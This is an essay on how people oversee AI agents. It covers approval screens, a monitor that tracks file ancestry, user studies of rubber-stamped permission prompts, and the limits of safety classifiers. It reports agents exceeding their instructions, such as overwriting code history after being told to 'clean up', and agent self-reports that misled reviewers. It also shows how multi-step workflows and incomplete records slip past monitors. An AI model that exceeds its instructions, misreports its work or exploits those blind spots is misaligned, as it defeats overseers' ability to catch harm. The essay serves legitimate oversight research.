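The refund agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it asks to update the card on a customer's account, and a day later asks to refund 600 to the card on file. If an attacker supplied the new card, approving both requests sends the refund to the attacker, although neither request looks unusual alone.

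The forbidden outcome is still a safety property, since the trace shows which data went into the file and where the file went. A monitor can enforce it if it tracks the ancestry of each file:

`ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(every input used to write it)`

The rule is cautious because a file counts as derived from the raw rows even if the agent only read them and copied nothing. Before a consequential action, the proposed monitor compares the action's combined effect with the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the ancestry record has gaps, "unknown".

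A theorem about separate calls doesn't cover such workflows. *Subjects, Not Authors* describes them as probably the most important threat that its design leaves open, because planning agents work by dividing a goal into steps.

### Showing the combined consequence

The researchers also designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which shows the user's original restriction word for word and the exact pending call. A statement above the buttons uses the call's history to explain that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the statement with the restriction herself. She can open the recorded events behind the statement, which come from a trusted recorder rather than the agent's account of its work.

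A study compared four screens with 80 unpaid volunteers from social media, 20 per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that violated the user's restriction.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
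| Arguments, restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last two screens contain the same facts, so the difference between them measures the effect of the arrangement. After statistical adjustment, the difference favoured the new screen by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it is unclear whether the arrangement helps. More information was clearly associated with fewer harmful approvals, although reviewers also took about twice as long. For violations that depended on several intermediate steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 with either screen.

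All the statements in the study were correct, but in practice they would depend on the monitor, and a violation that it misses never appears on the screen. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless requests. When it blocked violations and unknowns without a person, runs with a forbidden effect fell from 52 to six of 120 for one small model and from 58 to seven for another. The agents completed slightly fewer harmless tasks. With incomplete records, the monitor found only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 69 when the records were complete.

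### How closely people read

People learned to click through dialogs long before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell in which people tended to accept consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate. It also cites a 2012 study of Android users, few of whom paid attention to the permission screens or understood them.

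Better displays can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface for reviewing a web-browsing agent's finished work. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both this interface and the ordinary record of steps to judge whether the agent's answers were correct.

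| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

These figures are uncertain because there were only 12 participants. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. A likely reason for the false confidence is that the interface relied on the agent's reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green check mark. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In another earlier study, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

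Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts in everyday use, and later reported the 97% cited above. A high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, is more informative. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and they had less to lose in a test environment than on their own computers.

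Experienced users don't necessarily review more closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users gave the agent even more freedom.

### Fewer, better-chosen prompts

A common reply is that people would review well if systems asked them rarely and only about important actions. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Users evidently read plans more closely. But the 39% doesn't measure how well they notice danger, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

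Even at the start of a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fewer prompts might prevent the decline in rejections during a session, but they would not explain why testers rejected so few dangerous commands at the start.

A system that rarely asks for approval also needs a filter to decide when to ask. Of the 937 dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier blocked, the testers had approved 800. If the classifier had referred these commands to people instead of blocking them, and they had responded the same way, 85% would have run. The testers might have been more careful with a rare prompt that carried a warning, but the experiment didn't test this. They also blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed.

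The classifier can misjudge what the user has consented to. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had exceeded its instructions, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize overwriting its history.

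A more cautious rule for when to prompt a person can also produce more prompts. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, flagging every change of class, along with some other sensitive edits, raised the share of drafts that needed human review from 36.8% to 71.1%. Most of those drafts were attacks, so the share would be much lower in ordinary use, but the stricter filter would still send people several times as many drafts as the looser one.

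The choice of prompts may matter less than what each one contains. In the study with 80 volunteers, everyone made the same number of decisions, but the share of harmful requests they approved ranged from 24.2% to 55.0%, depending on the screen. A comparison of oversight strategies, summarized in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), found that the strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they could correct them. A team could let the ancestry monitor block clear violations and ask a person only when it returns "unknown". In the monitor's test, that would have meant eight prompts for 240 requests, but nobody has measured how well people decide such cases.

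Half of the requests in the volunteers' study were harmful, whereas a refund clerk may see one harmful request in a thousand and stop expecting any. None of these studies tested staff in that position. The shop can estimate `c` for its own reviewers by occasionally showing them an invented refund that breaks its rules and recording their decision without paying anything. If they reject all 30 of 30 such refunds, the shop can conclude with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 10% of refunds of that kind, provided they can't recognize the tests.
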